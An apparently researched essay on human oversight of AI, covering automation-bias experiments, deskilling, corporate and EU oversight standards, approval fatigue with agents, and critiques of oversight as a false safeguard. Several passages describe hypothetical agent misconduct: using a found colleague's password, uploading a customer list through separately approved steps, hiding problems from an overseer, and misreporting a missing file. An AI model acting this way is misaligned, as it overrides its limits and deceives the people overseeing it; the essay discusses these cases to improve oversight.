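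The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job and because nobody risked a lawsuit or displeasing a boss. The fair systems were fair only in that they left out two characteristics, and they still used income, which can differ between men and women. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, and 55% of them often used software to support their decisions, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results.

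Oversight worked better in a comparison of recruitment methods. Recruiters working alone produced candidate lists with a fairer gender balance than AI did, and recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people by hand produced the fairest lists. These recruiters could add candidates the AI had missed, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose between two applicants.

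### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may become less able to catch a system's mistakes after using it for a year. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps in the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI software in colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

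Because the study was observational, something other than the AI might have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The later group also included more men, who have adenomas more often, but its patients were slightly younger.

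The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. They couldn't adjust for how rushed the doctors were, and had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is some evidence that the doctors weren't missing many of the most worrying growths.

A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

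| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's results before and after using the AI.

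Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect the software to help again tomorrow may look less carefully today, but become careful again once the software is gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive without losing their skill. That would still be a problem for oversight, because an overseer normally works with the system every day.

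The Norwegian trial's results don't rule out a modest loss. The less experienced doctors averaged about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some decline. Three of them also did fewer than, or only slightly more than, 20 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

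AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and reported better results for those who had trained with it. But the study included only six doctors.

These studies all measured how many growths doctors find with the software switched off, not how well they catch the software's mistakes. The two abilities are probably related, since a doctor who no longer searches the whole picture won't notice what the software fails to mark.

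### Why some reviews work better

Review seems to work best when the reviewer can check the AI's answer against something other than the AI. The knee clinicians had the scan and the patient's medical history, and many could have made the diagnosis alone. The professionals choosing between applicants had to predict how a stranger would perform from the same few facts the AI had used, so they had little basis for knowing when the AI was wrong.

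Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss many. In the mammography experiment, when the suggested rating was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

BrainFacts reports that in hiring, people made better use of AI when it rated candidates on several factors than when it gave each one a single score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help. This suggests that small print telling users to check the answer, which many products rely on, may not help either.

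The effect of review time is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied it by itself. In the knee experiment, clinicians without sports medicine training spent an average of 16.1 seconds on each scan without AI and 8.9 seconds with it. They were also far more accurate with AI, so the shorter time did no harm overall, though it may well have done some harm on the scans where the AI was wrong.

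Feedback might help reviewers, but these experiments didn't test it. Reviewers can't learn to override more wisely without finding out which overrides were right. In lending, this feedback would be incomplete, because a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have.

A reviewer who forms a judgment before seeing the machine's answer should be more independent. The low-confidence knee scans, which clinicians read better without AI, somewhat support this. But the recruiters did best when they saw the AI's suggestions first. This may be because a diagnosis can lead a clinician to stop looking for an answer, while a list of candidates gives a recruiter somewhere to start. A teacher checking an essay score is closer to the clinicians, and would probably do better to read the essay first.

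### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experiments usually contain far more errors than a real system would make. In one experiment, 12 of the 40 relevant mammograms came with a wrong suggestion. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. With so few participants, researchers need this many errors to measure how well people catch them. But someone who sees a mistake every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one a month. Reviewers at work may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers in experiments do.

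Reviewers at work also have resources that experiments take away. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. The knee clinicians did none of this. They checked for the same injury 200 times in a row, with no patient depending on the answer. Real responsibility might make people more careful, but it might also make them reluctant to contradict a system their employer has paid for, as the interviews with recruiters and bankers suggest. In an editorial on the experiment with biased AI, Rohan Khera of Yale University and co-authors expected the usual time pressure on clinicians to make automation bias worse.

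Most experiments are also too short to show what happens as people get used to a system. Over months, a reviewer might learn where the software tends to fail, or might stop checking its output. Studies of real workplaces can follow people for that long, but they have trouble separating the effect of the AI from everything else that changed, as in Poland.

Workplaces often don't know the right answers. The knee researchers could check most diagnoses against surgery or a panel of specialists, and so count both the errors clinicians caught and the correct answers they wrongly changed. An employer that looks only at its override records sees how often people disagreed with the system, but not who was right. A school can check its grades by having experienced examiners re-mark a random sample of essays. To find out how many of its refusals were mistakes, a bank would have to lend to some people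 it would normally turn down and see whether they repay.

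## Turning the principle into design standards

An overseer who sees the machine's answer first and has only a minute per case will probably miss many of its errors. Telling overseers to be careful seems to achieve little, but product designers can change the screen, the workload and what happens when nobody responds. To do that, they need requirements specific enough to implement, which a few companies and standards bodies have tried to write.

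### Microsoft's seven requirements

Microsoft (2022) wrote version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard for its own product teams. The company had formally adopted six broad principles in 2018, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In a blog post announcing the new version, Microsoft (2022) explained that the Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, then matches tools to the requirements. Human oversight is Goal A5, which comes under accountability and applies to every AI system the company makes. It has seven requirements:

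1. Identify the people who will run, troubleshoot, oversee and control the system, and record their duties in the impact assessment.
2. Work out what they need from the product, including its screens, alerts, reports and teaching materials.
3. Design those things or, if another company controls the screens, give that company guidance.
4. Decide how to test whether people can carry out each oversight task in realistic conditions.
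5. Set criteria that the product should meet before release.
6. Run the tests on a nearly finished version and document the results.
7. If the product misses a criterion, agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it.

A team building software that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments might name a clerk who checks payments, a finance manager who can halt them and an engineer who investigates faults. Under the second requirement, these people must be able to understand what the software is for, how to work with it, how to interpret its behaviour, and when and how to override or interrupt it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This list is close to the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed the year before.

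The fourth requirement is probably the most valuable, because a product can have a stop button that nobody manages to use in time. The team could test this by giving ten clerks a normal morning's invoices with some wrong ones mixed in, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.

However, the Standard doesn't specify how many they should catch. One team could require 95%, while another could require only that every clerk finds the stop button. Missing a criterion doesn't automatically block the release either, whereas the 5Rights code tells companies that can't meet it to keep their products away from children.

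Goal A5 also requires testing only before release, whereas several of the Standard's other goals require teams to decide how often to repeat their evaluations afterwards. This omission is significant because a clerk who does well in a one-morning test may have stopped reading invoices by the sixth month. A separate goal partly fills the gap for systems that inform decisions by or about people. It requires repeated checks that both the decision-makers and the people subject to the decisions can interpret the system's output reasonably well.

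### Naming the overseer before writing the software

The first requirement refers teams to the *impact assessment*, a document on how the system could affect people, organisations and society. Teams complete it early, typically while defining the product, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. Microsoft's guide to the assessment has a section on identifying the people the Standard's goals concern.

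If the invoice team realizes early on that it can't name anyone with time to check payments, it can still plan a slower or less autonomous product. A team that discovers this a week before launch will be tempted to add a line telling users to review all payments instead.

Teams must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. They also use it to identify "sensitive uses", which they report to the company's Office of Responsible AI. These uses may have to meet further requirements. If a product for a sensitive use misses an oversight criterion, that office has to help draw up the plan.

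Version 2 still seems to be the latest public one. *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, an outside guide that maps the Standard to controls for financial firms, listed it as current in May 2026. Microsoft called the Standard a "living document" at publication, but the text predates the wide use of AI agents. Microsoft has addressed agents partly through newer tools. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes software for evaluating agents, including RAMPART, which turns the findings of simulated attacks into repeatable tests. These tools can show how an agent behaves, but a team would still have to test whether the person supervising it can keep up.

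### A model that would rather fail the task

Microsoft has also begun to write rules for how its models behave. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, set up a team to build "humanist" systems that stay subordinate and controllable. In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules.

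Suppose the invoice software can't open a supplier's portal because its password has expired, but finds a colleague's password in an old email. Under the draft code, it should report that it couldn't finish rather than use the colleague's password. This rule addresses the "persistence" that Anthropic blamed for most of Claude's unintended actions.

The software around the model still has to block forbidden actions, because a rule of conduct doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A model that gives up when it should will also hand more work back to people, and some of them may respond by loosening its restrictions.

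Microsoft had not used the draft code in training when the draft was published. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the code changes what any model does.

### The European and international standards

Companies preparing for the AI Act are waiting for a different kind of standard, written by recognised standards bodies. If a company follows a *harmonised* standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements themselves.

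No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

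According to VDE, a German engineering association, CEN and CENELEC first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The draft covers several matters that the Act leaves vague, including how quickly a person needs to react, overload and conflicting duties, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and the draft has separate clauses on awareness of this bias and testing for it. The draft also limits the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to its customers, which could make it harder to sell a poorly designed product by relying on long instructions.

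DIN lists three categories of oversight measure: reviewing past outputs, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. All three are on-the-loop arrangements in Baum and Laux's sense. The clearest gate is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the draft calls for technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

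CEN and CENELEC could publish the final standard without a formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows this for delayed AI standards if the comment stage ends in approval, with any comments left for the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, and it may well save months. But if they skip the vote on this standard, a weakness that someone pointed out in September 2026 could remain in the first published text.

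Overseers also need records to review, and the logging standard is slightly further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that an international logging standard had reached its final draft, though neither document was finished.

Outside the EU, the international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight for organisations of any type. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as an extension of an earlier technical specification, TS 8200. The draft stage began in November 2025, and ISO/IEC accepted comments until 16 February 2026. Such guidance may help a company organise oversight, but following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

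### What each design measure is for

Product teams can choose from a fairly well-known set of measures, each of which addresses a particular failure and has its own weakness.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | An output takes effect before anyone sees it | A busy reviewer may approve without reading |
| Timed veto | Work stops whenever a reviewer is slow | The output goes ahead if the reviewer is away |
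| Stop and undo | A fault keeps spreading after someone notices it | Some actions are irreversible |
| Threshold that sends cases to a person | Reviewers spend their time on easy cases | The system may be confident and wrong |
| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Nobody may read them |
| Evidence before the machine's answer | The answer sways the reviewer | Each review takes longer |
| Caseload limit | Reviewers have too little time to think | The remaining cases wait or need more staff |
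| Training | Reviewers don't know how the system tends to fail | Warnings alone do little |
| Planted errors | Managers can't tell careful review from rubber-stamping | Reviewers may learn to recognise them |

Small details can decide whether a measure works. A 24-hour veto window that starts on Friday evening expires before anyone returns on Monday. The team could count only working hours, or start the clock when a reviewer opens the case. The second option makes the veto almost a gate, because a case nobody opens never goes ahead.

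A product often needs a way to undo the system's last action as well as a way to stop the next one. If a manager halts the invoice software halfway through a batch, someone has to know which suppliers have already been paid. The European draft therefore treats reversing an output and bringing the system to a safe state as separate functions. Because a bank transfer is hard to recall, the easiest way to provide undo is to hold the day's payments until late afternoon and let people cancel them before then.

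Review thresholds and caseload limits have to fit together. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and sends the least certain 15% to a reviewer, who has six hours for reading and needs three minutes per case. The reviewer can handle 120 of the 150 cases. The designers have to decide whether to hold the other 30, send them to a second reviewer or let them through unread. If they don't, the reviewer will probably read faster to get through all 150.

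Showing the evidence first works best if the reviewer also has to commit to an answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own answer before they see the machine's, which makes them less likely to shift towards it. The record also lets an auditor count how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the machine's answer and check whether the changes were improvements.

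Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes more planted errors than most teams would expect. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 87%. A small office would need months to plant that many, but even ten can expose a reviewer who catches none. The software must also remove every planted error before it takes effect, or the office will pay a fake supplier.

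### Why approving every step produces fatigue

An AI agent that writes code or handles office work may take hundreds of small steps to finish one task. Many agents stop and show a permission prompt before certain steps, such as running a command or editing a file.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a good agent proposes is probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users who nearly always approve have little reason to keep reading the prompts.

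If an agent shows 120 prompts a day, reading each one properly for 30 seconds takes an hour, while glancing at each for two seconds takes four minutes. The user who glances saves 56 minutes every day and is worse off only on the rare day when a prompt is dangerous. This is called approval fatigue, and it can easily affect intelligent, well-meaning people.

Many users eventually stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users automatically approved all of its coding agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from in the loop to on the loop, which may be better oversight than clicking through prompts but works only while they are watching.

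Approving steps one at a time also hides their combined effect. An agent might copy a customer list to a temporary folder, compress the folder, and upload the compressed file to an outside server. A user could reasonably approve the first two steps, and might approve the third without remembering what the file contains. Mitchell and colleagues note that to judge a step properly, a user has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and everything it has already done, and that current interfaces don't support this.

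People take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts are usually sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

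Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when they have to step in.

They apply this to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, an understanding of the situation, and skill in the underlying work. Someone who relies on agents all day uses all three less, so they weaken. The person becomes worse at judging the agent's work but continues to approve it.

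When training a model, developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that it did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward such summaries without any developer intending it, which would make the next user's review even shallower. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might even choose plans that keep a problem hidden.

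The evidence for these steps is uneven. Approval fatigue is well supported by users' accounts and fits what is known about repetitive work. The claim that agents erode skill rests partly on studies of other activities, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. The colonoscopy studies, which measured skill at work more directly, had conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility but don't report a case of it. A company could look for such a loop by checking whether its agent words summaries more confidently as users tire during long sessions.

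They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. This is persuasive about the next few years, but it leaves open whether users would learn to supervise a product that stayed the same for a decade.

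### What they would change

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies between developers who build agents and organisations that use them. Developers should ask people to make fewer, more important decisions. An agent could work freely within set limits, finish a logical unit of work, and then show all the changes together. This would help with the customer list if the agent hasn't yet carried out the upload, because the user would see the copying and the planned upload on one screen. Software can check beforehand anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a total adds up.

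The decisions that remain would require more effort from the user. Before a consequential action, the product could offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept, or ask the user what assumption their approval depends on. Users would find such questions maddening 120 times a day, so this approach only works if the product first reduces the number of prompts.

Organisations should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and share long or high-stakes supervision among several people. Staff should regularly do the underlying work without AI. The overseer shouldn't benefit when an output is approved, and managers should drop targets that reward volume. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason not to find problems.

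Another suggestion is to measure the oversight itself. A manager could check whether review times fall while the approval rate stays constant, whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, or whether they miss planted errors. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. Someone can also test the agent by deliberately deleting a file, asking for a summary of it, and checking whether the agent admits that it can't provide one.

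Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data in appraisals. People also adjust to whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game this way, because the reviewer has to find them.

Unlike the other measures, breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they can still help after that judgement has weakened.

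### Whether friction defeats the purpose

People use agents to save time, and every pause reduces the time saved. If a task takes five minutes by hand and reviewing the agent's version takes three, the agent saves two minutes. A one-minute form halves that saving, and a two-minute form removes it. Users may also choose a competitor that asks fewer questions. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

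This objection holds when an agent must pause before every step, because most steps in a coding task are harmless and easy to reverse. It is much less convincing for the few actions that could lose data or money. If an agent saves an hour a day and one careful approval takes three minutes, the user keeps 95% of the time saved.

Any estimate of the time saved also has to account for time later spent on mistakes. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that oversight should take a little time at first and save much more later. Whether it does depends on how often errors occur and how long each takes to fix. Suppose an extra minute of review on each of 100 tasks prevents one mistake that would take three hours to fix. The reviewer spends 100 minutes to save 180. If the mistake would take only an hour to fix, the extra review takes more time than it saves. A team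 needs its own data on errors and repair times to know which case applies, and few teams will have that data before launch.

### Four hundred invoices a day

Suppose an agent prepares 400 invoice payments a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to compare each invoice with the order and the supplier's details. The company could have clerks check every payment, only the largest ones, or a random sample.

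| Choice | Invoices checked | Time per day | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 400 | 20 hours | Tired clerks approve without reading |
| Check the 25 largest | 25 | 75 minutes | Nobody sees errors in smaller invoices |
| Sample 5% of the other 375 | 19 | 57 minutes | Rare errors and large one-off errors get through |
| Check the 25 largest and the sample | 44 | 2 hours 12 minutes | Rare errors in smaller invoices get through |

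Checking every invoice properly would take three clerks 6 hours 40 minutes each. One person working an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds per invoice, less than half the time a proper check takes. The company would be paying a full salary for a check that probably catches only the obvious mistakes.

Checking the 25 largest invoices protects the most money per minute. If they make up 60% of the day's spending, the clerk covers 60% of the money in 6% of the time it would take to check every invoice. But a dishonest supplier can avoid the check by splitting one €30,000 bill into ten of €3,000 each. Taking the 25 largest each day is a little harder to exploit than a fixed limit, since the supplier can't know exactly where the cut-off will fall. Small errors can also get through, so an agent that overpays hundreds of suppliers by €20 each could go unnoticed for a long time.

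A random sample is good at finding that sort of fault. If one in ten of the smaller invoices is faulty, a day's sample has roughly an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault affects four of the 375, the chance is about 19% on any one day and 65% over a working week. By then the company has paid most of the 20 or so faulty invoices. A single fake invoice has about a one in 20 chance of being sampled. These figures assume the clerk recognises the problem on seeing it.

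When a clerk checks a sample from a batch of 400 invoices that an agent is paying, a person, or software that the agent can't influence, must choose the sample. The company has to decide what a bad invoice in the sample means for the rest of the batch. If the agent has already sent the money, the clerk can only correct future payments and try to recover the past ones. If the agent holds the batch until four o'clock, one bad invoice can stop all 400 payments. The company could release the batch at four unless the clerk objects, or only once the clerk signs off. Requiring sign-off is safer when the clerk is ill, but suppliers will wait for their money.

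The combined approach can still miss an isolated small fraud, and invoice size is a poor guide to finding one. A new supplier or a change of bank details is probably a better sign. If 15 invoices a day fall into either group, checking them takes another 45 minutes and brings the total to just under three hours. Software can compare every invoice with its order and look for duplicates, using almost no staff time.

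That still leaves the case of a familiar supplier that charges €900 for work it never did and whose bank details haven't changed. The clerk might miss it even with the invoice on the screen, because the paperwork would match. Whoever ordered the work is most likely to notice, so before preparing the payment, the agent could ask that person to confirm that the work was done. But if the agent sent this request for every invoice, it would soon become another prompt that people approve without reading.

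## Whether oversight is a false safeguard

Caseload limits, planted errors and other design measures assume that human review is worth improving. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring review can leave the public worse protected, because it makes bad systems look safe. The argument has four steps:

1. Policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person can correct them.
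2. People can't reliably correct them.
3. The requirement therefore leaves most of the harm in place, but makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was reviewing the output, and the officials and vendors who chose the system escape it.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. The term doesn't cover audits, public inquiries or committees, so someone can accept the whole argument and still want people to supervise AI in other ways.

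### What the 41 policies ask for

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial uses of risk scores in the United States. Courts use one score to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the other to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

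Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that such a rule, read literally, doesn't apply if anyone is even nominally involved. This objection has less force in Europe, where regulators don't accept token involvement. Many of the twenty also let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and some won't know they can ask.

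Fourteen documents emphasise that a person keeps the discretion to disagree with the system, but Green argues that people often use this discretion badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

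The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. The American judges could already overrule the algorithm. Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

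The evidence isn't all on one side. Green acknowledges a study of Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

### How a safeguard could do harm

Green's main example of false reassurance is the 2016 Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to use them with discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because scores that aren't allowed to change any sentences can't improve them, which leaves no reason to use the scores.

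This doesn't quite follow, because a score could make no difference to one defendant's sentence and still change others. But Green is right that the court relied on the judge's discretion to settle its doubts about the tool without asking whether judges use that discretion well.

An agency can also change how it describes a tool when criticized. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review.

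In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

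Green adds that even perfect reviewers couldn't make this system acceptable, because it would still expand surveillance of the city's Black residents. Better oversight might make the system harder to oppose. This is an objection to police facial recognition itself, and it will persuade only people who already think that even accurate facial recognition would be wrong.

### Justify it first, then ask the public

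Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than simply removing the reviewers. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first check that the use shouldn't be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how strongly rigorous, open testing supports the algorithm.

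| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is untrustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency must show that the reviewer improves the results. Until it has that evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work. Researchers would test the oversight first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

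The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Nevada would have had to show that referees can catch the mistakes of its planned benefit-appeals tool in five minutes. That seems reasonable to ask before thousands of people's income depends on the tool.

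The approval stage is less convincing. A council with forty technical reports to read could itself end up approving tools without scrutiny, and a majority might approve a tool that mostly affects a minority. Companies have no electorate, so only the first stage carries over easily to commercial products. Advance approval also would not have caught the technical fault in the Massachusetts essay scores, because the fault appeared while the system was in use.

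### The moral crumple zone

Green's fourth step draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is the operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, and objects only that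 so much of the blame fell on them.

The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A sudden, well-publicised accident is more likely to produce a moral crumple zone, because reporters need an explanation before anyone has examined the software.

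### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

Two months later, federal investigators issued a preliminary report describing failures in the car's software, which had not recognised the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and its built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo's own system would have stopped the car in time. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone.

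Elish wrote before the courts had dealt with the case and studied public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, so the outcome is a useful test of whether the idea extends to the law. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

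The criminal outcome fits Elish's account well, since the only person convicted was the one closest to the accident. But the driver had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road and brake, and in November 2019 federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors.

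In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the driver had causal power, but hours of watching a car drive itself had strained her self-control. That doesn't excuse her, since many people would have kept their eyes on the road. But a company that employs people to watch an automated system for hours should expect and plan for some of them to stop watching. The driver can deserve blame and still be a moral crumple zone if she also bears some of the company's share. The settlement and the investigators' findings put part of that share back on Uber, while the criminal law left it with her.

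In legal scholarship, *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to those outside it, and points out that contracts often distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against laws "scapegoating" people for failures that are often beyond their control. An overseer who could never be held responsible might be less attentive, though. Green wouldn't give operators complete immunity, but would reduce their share of the blame when leaders adopted a flawed system or had no evidence that anyone could oversee it.

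### Humanwashing

A company can mislead people about oversight before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call this *humanwashing*, after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Someone humanwashes an AI system by mentioning a human in the loop to make the system look good, without disclosing the system's possible downsides. The aim may be to reassure customers or to avoid regulation.

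Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who comes across the phrase ask whether the person is involved in training the system or in its live decisions. If it is live decisions, they suggest asking what effect the person supposedly has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

These are good questions for a school or hospital that is buying software, but "no evident effect" is too broad. A careful reviewer of a good system may rarely change anything, and a company that has never measured its reviewers' effect may sincerely believe in them. Failing to measure it is negligent, but it differs from using a nominal reviewer to avoid a law.

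Wilson and colleagues show that companies have a motive for humanwashing, but don't document a company that appointed a reviewer for this reason. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what so-called humans in the loop actually do. Until someone does that research, nobody can say how common humanwashing is.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

Green mostly judges reviewers by whether they improve decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons, and identify nine roles that person can play. The examples in the table are illustrative.

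| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A caseworker reverses a mistaken finding of fraud |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot fails |
| Justificatory | A judge gives reasons for a sentence |
| Dignitary | An official listens to an applicant before refusing a benefit |
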